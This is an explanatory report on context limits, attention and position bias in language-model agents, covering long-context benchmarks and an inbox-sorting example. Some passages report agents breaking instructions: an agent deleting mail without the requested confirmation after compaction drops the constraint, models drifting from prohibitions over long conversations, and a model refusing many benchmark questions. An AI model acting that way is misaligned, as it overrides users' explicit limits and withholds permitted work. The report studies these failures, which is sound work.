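# Context limits and attention failures in language-model agents

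## How a language-model agent holds information while it works

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model, which produces text by predicting how a given text continues, outputs a request for a tool, such as a mail search or a computer command. The program runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then selects the next step. Companies now use such agents to debug software and answer customers, in runs of tens or hundreds of steps.

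At each step, the model works from a limited stretch of text. A message or instruction outside that stretch does not affect what the model does next, and one inside it can have less effect than the user expects. The agent can therefore seem forgetful, overlooking a sentence in a long contract or dropping an instruction it followed an hour earlier. Developers have responded with stronger models and room for far more text, but it is an open question whether this eliminates such lapses or makes them appear in larger tasks instead.

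### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or a piece of a long one. For Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. At that rate, a 500-word e-mail is about 625 to 830 tokens.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, this limit covers the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), every message and tool result, images and documents, tool definitions, and the output the model is producing, including any reasoning it writes before it answers. The model's training data is not in the window.

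The largest current context windows from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about a million tokens, or 600,000 to 800,000 English words at Google's conversion rate. Anthropic lists 1 million for its newer models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and 200,000 for its older ones. OpenAI's *Models* lists 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same figure for two newer models, which, judging by their prices, are the GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to 1 million for that model. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites Google's model card for Gemini 4 Neon's limit of up to 1 million, input and output combined.

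The usable space is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. OpenAI also doubles the input price of the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, so anyone building an agent on the model has a reason to keep the text well below the limit. Anthropic charges one rate across the window for all its million-token models except the small Claude Haiku 5.5. Windows of this size are fairly new in some product lines. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was Anthropic's first Opus model with one, initially only in beta (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*).

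### One inbox, three turns

Suppose a user connects an agent to her mail and writes: "Sort my inbox. File the newsletters, flag whatever needs an answer this week, and don't delete anything until I confirm." The last clause is a side constraint, an instruction about how the agent may do the task, and it applies until the task is over.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what enters the context window. In this example, it first sends the model the system prompt, the definitions of a few mail tools and the user's request. In the first turn (one pass of the loop), the model calls a tool to list messages, and the scaffold fetches the sender, date and subject of the newest 200. In the second turn, the model retrieves the full text of 30 messages that might need an answer, which adds about 15,000 words. In the third, it flags nine messages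 and files 60 newsletters, and the mail program returns a line of confirmation for each. The token counts below are invented but typical.

| | What enters the window | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | System prompt, tool definitions, the user's request | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| Turn 1 | The model's call for a list; 200 senders, dates and subjects | 8,200 | 11,250 |
| Turn 2 | The model's call for 30 messages; their full text | 20,300 | 31,550 |
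| Turn 3 | The model's calls to flag and file; the confirmations | 1,450 | 33,000 |

The model keeps nothing between calls, so at each turn the scaffold resends the whole history with the newest result at the end, and the total number of tokens only grows. Most of the growth comes from the mail program; the model wrote fewer than 1,000 of the 33,000 tokens. The clause about deletion, roughly ten tokens long, stays near the top while more and more of other people's mail accumulates below it.

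Tool definitions also take up space in the context window, even when the agent never calls the tools. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) added 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, averaging 482 tokens each, to a scripted conversation, which raised the mean context at the fifth turn from 2,639 tokens to 12,623. Reasoning from previous turns can take up space as well. Anthropic's system removes it from the history for older Claude models, but from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward the system keeps it by default, and it counts like any other input.

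Few models get any information about how full their context window is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 get a count of the remaining tokens after each tool call. According to Anthropic, no other Claude model does, although developers can give some of the others an explicit budget.

### How the model weighs the text in its window

Attention is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For the position it is working on, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. For each token up to that point it computes two more lists, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query is a search term, the key is a label on the token, and the value is the content that the token passes on if the label matches. The match between query $q$ and key $k_i$ gives a score, $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two lists. A function called softmax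 turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

In a simplified example, each word in "ask before deleting mail" is one token, and each token's value is a single number instead of a long list of them, as in a real model. The scores for the four tokens are 2, 0, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
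|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ask | 2 | 7.39 | 0.610 | 10 | 6.10 |
| before | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.00 |
| deleting | 1 | 2.72 | 0.225 | 4 | 0.90 |
| mail | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | 12.11 | 1 (rounded) | | 7.00 |

The output is 7.00, and most of it comes from "ask". Now let the score of "ask" fall from 2 to 0 because the query matches its key less well. Its weight drops to 0.175, its contribution to 1.75, and the output to 3.65. The word has not gone anywhere. It is still in the window, and the model still includes it in the average, but it has much less influence on what comes next. So the presence of a token in the window does not settle whether the model will act on it. (The weights always sum to one, so each added token also takes a little from the others, which matters more as inputs grow.)

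A real model runs many copies of this operation in parallel, across dozens of layers. No single weight decides an answer, so looking at one weight isn't a reliable way to find the cause of a particular lapse.

The attention formula does not account for word order. "Delete nothing, keep everything" and "keep nothing, delete everything" contain the same words, so for a given query a plain weighted average would treat them alike. Developers therefore build each token's position into the calculation. Early designs added a list of numbers representing position to each token. Many current designs rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. A fact's position can also change how reliably a model uses it, an effect known as position bias.

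### What users mean by "forgot"

When an agent misses something, users usually say that it forgot, a word that covers three different faults. A remedy for one of these faults may not work for another.

Sometimes the information doesn't fit in the context window. If the inbox holds 2,000 messages of the length in the example, their full text comes to about 1.3 million tokens, more than any of the windows above. Suppose a landlord's letter about renewing the lease is the 1,400th message, and the scaffold loads only the newest few hundred. The model never receives the letter. If the scaffold tried to send everything, Anthropic's interface would refuse the request with the error "prompt is too long". Trimming the input to fit avoids this error but causes problems when nobody tells the user.

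In other cases the information is in the window, but the model does not use it. The third paragraph of one of the 30 messages moves a reply deadline forward to Thursday. The agent loads the full text in turn 2 but does not flag the message in turn 3. A million-token window would have been about 3% full at the time, so a larger one would not have helped. Developers use the term "context rot" when performance falls as the input grows, even though the task is the same and everything fits in the window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises.

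Gamage gave 12 models eight formatting rules at the second turn of a scripted conversation about a software breakdown. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Each trial included a request for a long incident report at some point between turn 5 and turn 25, and Gamage checked the report against the rules by matching text. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number in all of them. The conversations peaked at roughly 35,000 tokens, far below the models' context limits, so the ban stayed in context throughout. Repeating the rules in time restored compliance, which suggests that the model could follow them but was failing to apply them.

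It is less clear how far this applies to real work. The ban on bullet points stands in for serious prohibitions, such as a ban on disclosing passwords, and Gamage says that nobody has yet tested whether those decay at the same rate. More than a quarter of the reports already broke the ban at turn 5, perhaps because incident reports are often written with bullet points. The models also read the rules in a file during the task, and a model may treat a file as less authoritative than its system prompt. Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, but ran the control that replaced the cloud-tool definitions with neutral ones of similar length on two other models, not on Mistral's. One model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules, so the decline is not universal.

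The remaining fault occurs when the scaffold removes or replaces information that was in the window. Some chat applications drop the oldest text first, and some scaffolds clear out old tool results. Long tasks more often use compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that work can continue. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running work, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed.

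In the inbox example, the summary might read: "Newsletters go to the Reading folder. 60 filed, nine messages flagged, 1,800 still to sort." This is accurate and would be useful to a person taking over the job, but it omits the instruction to ask before deleting. If the agent later decides to clear out some old promotions, it may delete them without asking because that instruction is not in its window. Something similar happened to a real user's mailbox in 2026.

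External memory can reduce such losses. It consists of files, databases or notes outside the context window that an agent can read and write. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes.

A bigger context window fixes the problem with the landlord's letter if the whole inbox fits. It delays the loss of the deletion clause, because the scaffold can wait longer before it summarises. It doesn't by itself prevent the overlooked deadline, and it may make such cases more common by letting in more text. To find out which fault occurred, someone has to read the exact text that the scaffold sent to the model at the step where things went wrong, which users seldom see.

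### Omission errors and wrong actions

An omission error is a failure to use, do or report something that the task required and that the agent had been given or could have looked up. If the agent had a search tool but never searched for the landlord's letter, it made an omission error, even though the letter never entered its context window. Missing a date that the landlord gave only by telephone is not an omission error, because the agent could not have looked it up.

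A wrong action is something the agent did and should not have done, such as filing an invoice among the newsletters because it misjudged the message. Omissions and wrong actions often occur together. When an agent deletes mail after the deletion clause has dropped out of its summary, the omission led to the wrong action. Some cases are borderline (the agent may have misfiled the invoice because it passed over the word "invoice"), but the distinction is useful because omissions are harder to find. A wrong action leaves an entry in the log, but an unflagged deadline does not, so a reviewer will notice it only by knowing independently what the agent should have flagged.

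The "omission constraints" in the title of Gamage's paper are prohibitions, which a model obeys by leaving something out, and the "commission constraints" are requirements. A model breaks an omission constraint by doing what it forbids, so this report uses the clearer term "prohibition" from here on. The experiment shows how a routine check can miss a broken prohibition. At turn 13, an operator who looked only for the incident number would have found it in every one of Mistral Large 3's reports, but 63% of those reports broke the ban on bullet points.

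## Facts placed in the middle of the input

The agent in the inbox example had the changed deadline in its context window but did not use it. One possible reason is the message's position among the other 29. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested for this kind of position bias by moving one relevant passage through the input, from start to end, and counting the correct answers at each position. The models and scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the design, and one group repeated it on much newer models in 2026.

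### One useful passage among many

Each input contained a set of Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, followed by a question. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors. Liu and colleagues used the passages that a search system rated most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were queries that people had typed into Google. A response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

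The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 passages, which averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. Liu and colleagues also asked each question with no passages, so that the model had to answer from what it had learned in training, and with only the passage that held the answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy for 20 passages.

| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right passage |
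|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, then rose 9 points when it moved to the last. The scores form a U-shaped curve across positions, higher at the start than at the end. When the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth passage, the model did worse than it did with no passages at all. A version with a larger context window, given 30 passages, scored below its own no-passage result at five of the seven positions tested, with a low of 50.5%.

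So in those cases the extra text made the model's answers worse, even though it contained the correct answer. Liu and colleagues did not isolate the reason. They told the model to use only the search results, and the distractors were on the same subject as the question. A model that missed the right passage may therefore have taken a wrong answer from a distractor when it could have answered correctly from memory.

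The well-known 20-point drop is largely a result for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The U-shaped curve is much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, whose best and worst scores differ by a little over 4 points, and LongChat's scores mostly decline as the fact moves away from the start. GPT-4 scored higher overall but still did worst when the fact was in the middle, though Liu and colleagues ran it on only 500 questions because of the cost.

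The distractors were in order of relevance, and a model might have learned from the web that the top search results are the best ones. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled them and told the models that the order was random. The U-shaped accuracy curve remained but was slightly flatter. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although accuracy went up.

Larger windows did not help with text that already fitted in the smaller ones. The 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position in the 20-passage test. In a more practical test, where the search results might not include the answer, going from 20 passages to 50 added only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, even though the 50 passages included the answer more often.

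### Looking up a random string

Choosing the right passage takes some judgement, so Liu and colleagues also ran a test that required none. They gave the models a list of paired random strings and asked for the partner of one of them, which an ordinary search function can do without error. The lists had 75, 140 or 300 pairs, up to about 15,000 tokens. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but the larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was at the worst position in the list.

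Putting the requested string before the list as well as after it raised the same model's accuracy to 100% with 300 pairs. This makes sense because such models can use only earlier text at each position. With the request only at the end, the model processes every pair before it has any information about which one matters. But the same change hardly affected question answering. It raised accuracy slightly when the answer was in the first passage and lowered it slightly elsewhere, so the late question can't be the whole explanation for the U-shaped pattern.

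### Why early tokens may have an advantage

The causal mask is the rule that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. It favours the start of the text because later tokens pass on content from earlier ones. Suppose there are three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. After one layer, the third token is an even mixture of all three. The next layer mixes the three evenly again, but half of the second token's content and a third of the third token's content now come from the first. The table shows what the third token consists of after each layer.

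| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of cumulative attention approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means. They also trained small networks to look up one of eight items, with the right item equally likely to be in any position. As the proof predicts, the bias towards early items grew with depth.

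The mask account also predicts that a model without the mask on its input should have less of this bias. Liu and colleagues had tested one such model, Flan-UL2, which reads the whole input in both directions before it writes. Its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points when the input stayed within the 2,048-token length used in training. On longer inputs it also did worse in the middle, so something other than the mask can produce a U-shaped curve too.

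Attention sinks are probably related. In many trained models, some attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention operation) put most of their weight on the first few tokens, even when those carry almost no meaning. Wu and colleagues argue that sinks form there because softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, so no token can cut its link to the first one. They cite earlier experiments consistent with this, in which replacing softmax with a function that can output zero weakened the sinks, and letting all tokens see a whole block of opening tokens produced sinks throughout the block.

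### Why recent tokens may have one too

Position encodings often pull in the opposite direction. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance, so within one layer the weight falls exponentially. The rotation method described earlier, known as RoPE, has a similar but much gentler effect. Wu and colleagues combined ALiBi with the causal mask and found that, after about $t$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

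$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes by which the token's content can reach the last position, and the second is the decay with distance. Their product is largest at $x^* = t/(e^m - 1)$. With 32 layers and $m = 0.1$, that is about 300 tokens back. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. But a single peak with lower values on either side is the opposite of a U, so these two factors alone don't explain the 2023 curve.

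In a real model, residual connections add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing it, so every position keeps much of its own content. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included these connections in the calculation, with their strength measured separately for each layer. They compared the predictions with ten trained models by measuring how strongly small changes to each input token affected the predicted next word. The measured profiles were often U-shaped. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.62 for the calculation without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of a model, the advantage of the start or the end moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

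Herasimchyk and colleagues provide good evidence about influence, but they leave it to future work to link the influence profile to missed answers. Their main measurements used texts of 256 tokens. Chowdhury (2026) gives the boldest version of the architectural explanation in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, deriving a U-shaped curve for an untrained network with no position encoding. At the end of the input, though, the derivation gives an advantage only to the final token. In the 2023 test, the final tokens were part of the question, so the derivation doesn't directly explain why models did well when the answer was in the last passage.

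### What training adds

A model's training may also reward it for recalling some positions more than others. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) borrowed two tasks from research on human memory, which has found that people also tend to remember the first and last items of a list best. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In the free-recall task, the model had to list all the words in any order. In the running-span task, it had to list only the last one to seven words.

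Models trained only on free recall had near-perfect scores, but they began with the start of the list, as people often do. Those trained only on running span were better at recalling the latest words. When Salvatore and colleagues trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, its accuracy became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled almost everything after the mixed training, and the only effect was that it tended to begin from either end of the list.

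They then disrupted the attention layers that had strong sinks on the first token. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shaped recall curve disappeared and recall dropped across the list, most visibly near the start. The change was not significant on running span. The sinks therefore seem to help when a task needs the whole list, and removing them would be a poor way to fix position bias.

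To check the role of left-to-right processing, the same researchers trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, favoured the start, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. This fits the mask account, but it isn't a clean test because the two networks differ in many other ways. The study shows that a mixture of demands can create the U, but not that ordinary training text contains this mixture or that the mixture caused GPT-3.5-Turbo's curve.

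Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy in their small networks was U-shaped across positions only when the training data favoured both the first and the last item. Networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned the advantage for the first item but not for the last.

If training contributes to the difficulty with facts in the middle, different training should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training the open model Mistral-7B on made-up questions about inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the answer could depend on a short stretch anywhere in the text. The paper reports that this largely overcame the difficulty. If so, training can largely offset any bias built into the architecture, though the result doesn't identify the original cause.

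One experiment suggests that the cause is not purely architectural. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured attention from the question to each document in ten open models, and found the most on the first and last documents. When they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together, the pattern disappeared. If only position in the token sequence mattered, the pattern should have remained. Yi and colleagues also found higher accuracy when the relevant documents received the most attention, but they changed attention by reordering the documents, so the test cannot separate the effect of attention from that of position.

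Most likely, the architecture biases a model towards the start and end of its input, and training and the layout of the text determine how much of that bias remains. How much each factor contributed in any commercial model is unknown.

### The same test in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used 20 documents, put the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. Their measure of position bias is the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst across the positions:

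$$\Delta = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the accuracy with the answer in position $k$. GPT-3.5-Turbo's spread in the 2023 table is 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points. These are the spreads in 2026, with the models answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
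| Qwen3-30B-MoE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-MoE | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the spread between the best and worst of five scores is 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement comes between 1.7 billion and about 30 billion parameters, after which the English figures barely change. Most models still score slightly higher at the ends of the input than in the middle. But 2.1 points on 500 questions is about ten questions, and chance alone will make the best and worst scores differ. The larger models may have little real bias left in English on this test.

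In Arabic, the spread is larger than in English for five of the eight models, including both DeepSeek models, where it exceeds 6 points. GPT-5.2 is an exception, with a spread of only 1.2 points. Model size alone evidently doesn't remove the bias in every language.

The 22-point and 2-point spreads come from different tests, so the drop between them does not measure three years of progress. Li and colleagues used different questions, scored answers by exact match, and used random distractors, which are easier to rule out than the near misses of 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also an unusually bad case, since Claude-1.3 had a spread of only 4.2 points in 2023.

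Li and colleagues also ran the two DeepSeek models in a mode where the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The curves became flatter, and they call such models "nearly immune" to position bias. For documents, the evidence comes from two models from one company. They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 38% of these, the version without reasoning had failed to sort out conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not picked out the most relevant one. They found no cause for the remaining third. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better judgement about the documents, which would help wherever the answer was placed.

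A small spread on one task doesn't guarantee a small one on another. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions through positions A to D and asked the models to think step by step. GPT-5.2's spread was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. In this test, the first option usually had the advantage, rather than both the first and last.

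The document test also covers only a small part of what an agent has to do. Twenty passages of the length used in 2023 come to about 3,000 tokens, or 0.3% of a million-token window. The bias can change shape with length, so inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens need their own tests. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, includes the same kind of experiment at up to 128,000 tokens. The models mostly did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

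All these document tests also include a question that tells the model what to look for, and in the repeat a single document is enough to answer it. Nobody asks the inbox agent about the deadline in the third paragraph, so it has to recognise that the sentence matters while it is sorting mail, and perhaps connect it with an earlier message about the same job. Position tests also don't cover instructions that the scaffold has summarised away. GPT-5.2's 2.1 points show that moving one short document hardly affects whether it finds an answer it has been asked for, but an agent could match that figure and still miss the deadline.

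## Finding and combining facts across a million tokens

The position tests filled only a tiny part of a large context window. How well a model handles a full one depends largely on how much of the text the task requires. A model needs only one sentence of a million-token text to find a door code, but nearly every line to count the complaints. The table lists the main tests across this range, with a short invented example of each.

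| Test | Miniature input | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | "The door code is 4471," somewhere in a collection of essays | What is the door code? (4471) | One sentence |
| NoLiMa | "Marta's flat looks out on the Colosseum," somewhere in a long book | Who lives in Rome? (Marta) | One sentence that hardly shares a word with the question |
| MRCR, eight needles | A long chat in which a user requests eight poems about rain, among many other things | Repeat the third poem about rain. | One of eight similar items, and their order |
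| GraphWalks | A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, D→F | Which points are two steps from A? (D and E) | Several lines, each of which shows where to look next |
| OOLONG | Thousands of app reviews, each with a date and a user number | Are more of the reviews positive or negative? | Nearly every line |

### One sentence, with and without shared words

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the researcher hides one sentence, the needle, in unrelated text and asks the model about it. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues point out in *Oolong* (2025) that a program could solve such a test almost trivially by showing a model each sentence separately and asking whether it is the needle. A high score therefore shows little more than that the model can find a sentence anywhere in its context window.

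The question usually also helps the model by repeating words from the needle. "What is the door code?" repeats two, so the model can find the sentence by matching them. *NOLIMA* (2025) argues that many tests for long inputs contain such literal matches, whether obvious or disguised, and introduces a test that minimizes them. Nothing in the sentence about Marta's flat matches the word "Rome", so the model has to supply the link from its general knowledge.

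This is very hard for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, an ordinary document question-answering task.

| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |
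| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |

Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a ninth of its score on QA-1 and more than half on NoLiMa. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so shared wording may not explain the whole gap. Missing knowledge, such as where the Colosseum stands, can't explain the drop either, because the task requires the same knowledge at both lengths. When the researchers adjusted the model's position encoding according to the question, its score rose to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. The model evidently had some of the knowledge already but failed to connect it with the right sentence.

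These models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model would probably do far better. The size of the improvement is hard to infer from the tests developers prefer to publish, because the questions in those tests name the thing to look for.

A model can also give the right answer without using the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters, about 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. In some versions, a second planted sentence contradicts what the model knows about the world, as a sentence placing the Colosseum in Vienna would. This check is useful for agents because a user's files may well contradict what the model learned in training, for example if an office has moved or a colleague has changed jobs.

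### The third poem out of eight

OpenAI's version of MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) consists of long artificial conversations in which a user requests many pieces of writing, some of them several times. In the hardest variant, eight of the pieces answer the same request, and the model has to reproduce a specific one, such as the third. The wrong pieces come from the same source as the right one, so the model can't tell them apart by style. Finding the third of eight drafts of a contract is a similar problem.

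A model that found all eight poems but could not determine their order would pick the right one 12.5% of the time. The table gives scores on the second version of the test, MRCR v2, for inputs of about 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

| Model | Score | Origin of the figure |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | Secondary reports |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76–78% | Secondary reports |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | Secondary reports |
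| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | Secondary reports |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

Only the last two come directly from a developer's document here, so the others deserve some caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 supports the direction of the first jump. It describes significant improvements in long-context reasoning over Opus 4.5 and lists MRCR v2 and GraphWalks as the model's two long-context tests.

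Astra's result is much better than Sol's. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, OpenAI reports 100.0% for Astra and 91.5% for Sol, so doubling the length lowered Sol's score by almost 18 points and Astra's by less than 4. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog on launch day that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long inputs. That seems fair for finding and copying one item among near-copies.

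Small differences between companies' scores mean less. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting (how much the model reasons before it answers), so a developer that reports a single setting will look slightly worse. Even for Opus 4.6 alone, the reported figures differ by about two points. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens is a different amount of text for Claude than for GPT. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measures length in characters for this reason. OpenAI's table has no MRCR figures for any Claude or Gemini model and came out before Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so it can't show whether Astra is ahead, or by how much.

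The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is the strangest entry. If both figures are right, the newer model scored less than half as much as its predecessor with the same nominal window. The most obvious explanation is that Opus 4.7 became worse at telling similar items apart, perhaps because Anthropic's training favoured other skills. A lower effort setting or a greater tendency to decline the task would also reduce the score. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to compare the two models' answers and count how often each returned the wrong poem, a garbled poem or no poem.

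Declining the task is a serious possibility. Another company's model, GPT-5.2, did very well on MRCR but scored below the older GPT-5 on OOLONG, largely because it refused so many questions.

### Following links

In GraphWalks, the input is a list of connections between points, and one type of question asks the model to do a breadth-first search, which means searching outwards from a starting point. In the miniature example, the model has to find that A leads to B and C before it can tell that the lines beginning with B and C matter. Those lines lead to D and E. Nothing in the question indicates that "B→D" is relevant, so the model can't collect the relevant lines in one pass.

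The amount of searching grows quickly with the number of steps. If every point leads to three others, a question about points three steps away requires the model to look up the starting point, then 3 points, then 9, and to report 27 names. Missing one connection at the first step removes 9 of those names from the answer.

*Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats, ranks seven models on such searches in inputs of more than 128,000 tokens. Claude Mythos Preview leads with 80.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. The figures are second-hand, and "more than 128,000" doesn't specify the actual lengths. Still, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 score lower here than on the reported MRCR test, GPT-5.5 by almost 29 points, even though the GraphWalks inputs can be much shorter. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has no GraphWalks score, so it is unclear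 whether the large improvement on MRCR extends to following links.

### Counting nearly every line

Bertsch and colleagues built OOLONG for questions whose answers depend on a large part of the input. Its synthetic half, OOLONG-synth, uses collections of short texts such as app reviews, news headlines and film reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model isn't given the category of each text, so to say whether positive reviews outnumber negative ones, it has to classify every review and add up the results. Other questions concern particular users or changes over time, such as whether a category became more common after a certain date.

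Each step is easy. The researchers chose texts that they could classify easily and removed those that two weaker models both got wrong. The difficulty comes from the number of steps, since an input of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500 app reviews.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
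| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4 is the highest score at 128,000 tokens in Bertsch and colleagues' full OOLONG results. Astra scores 96.3% on MRCR at eight times that length, but the OOLONG results don't include Astra or any other flagship model from the second half of 2026. OOLONG was hard for models that were strong around the end of 2025, but a newer model may score much higher.

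The scores also need some care because of the way OOLONG treats numbers. If the right count is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$$

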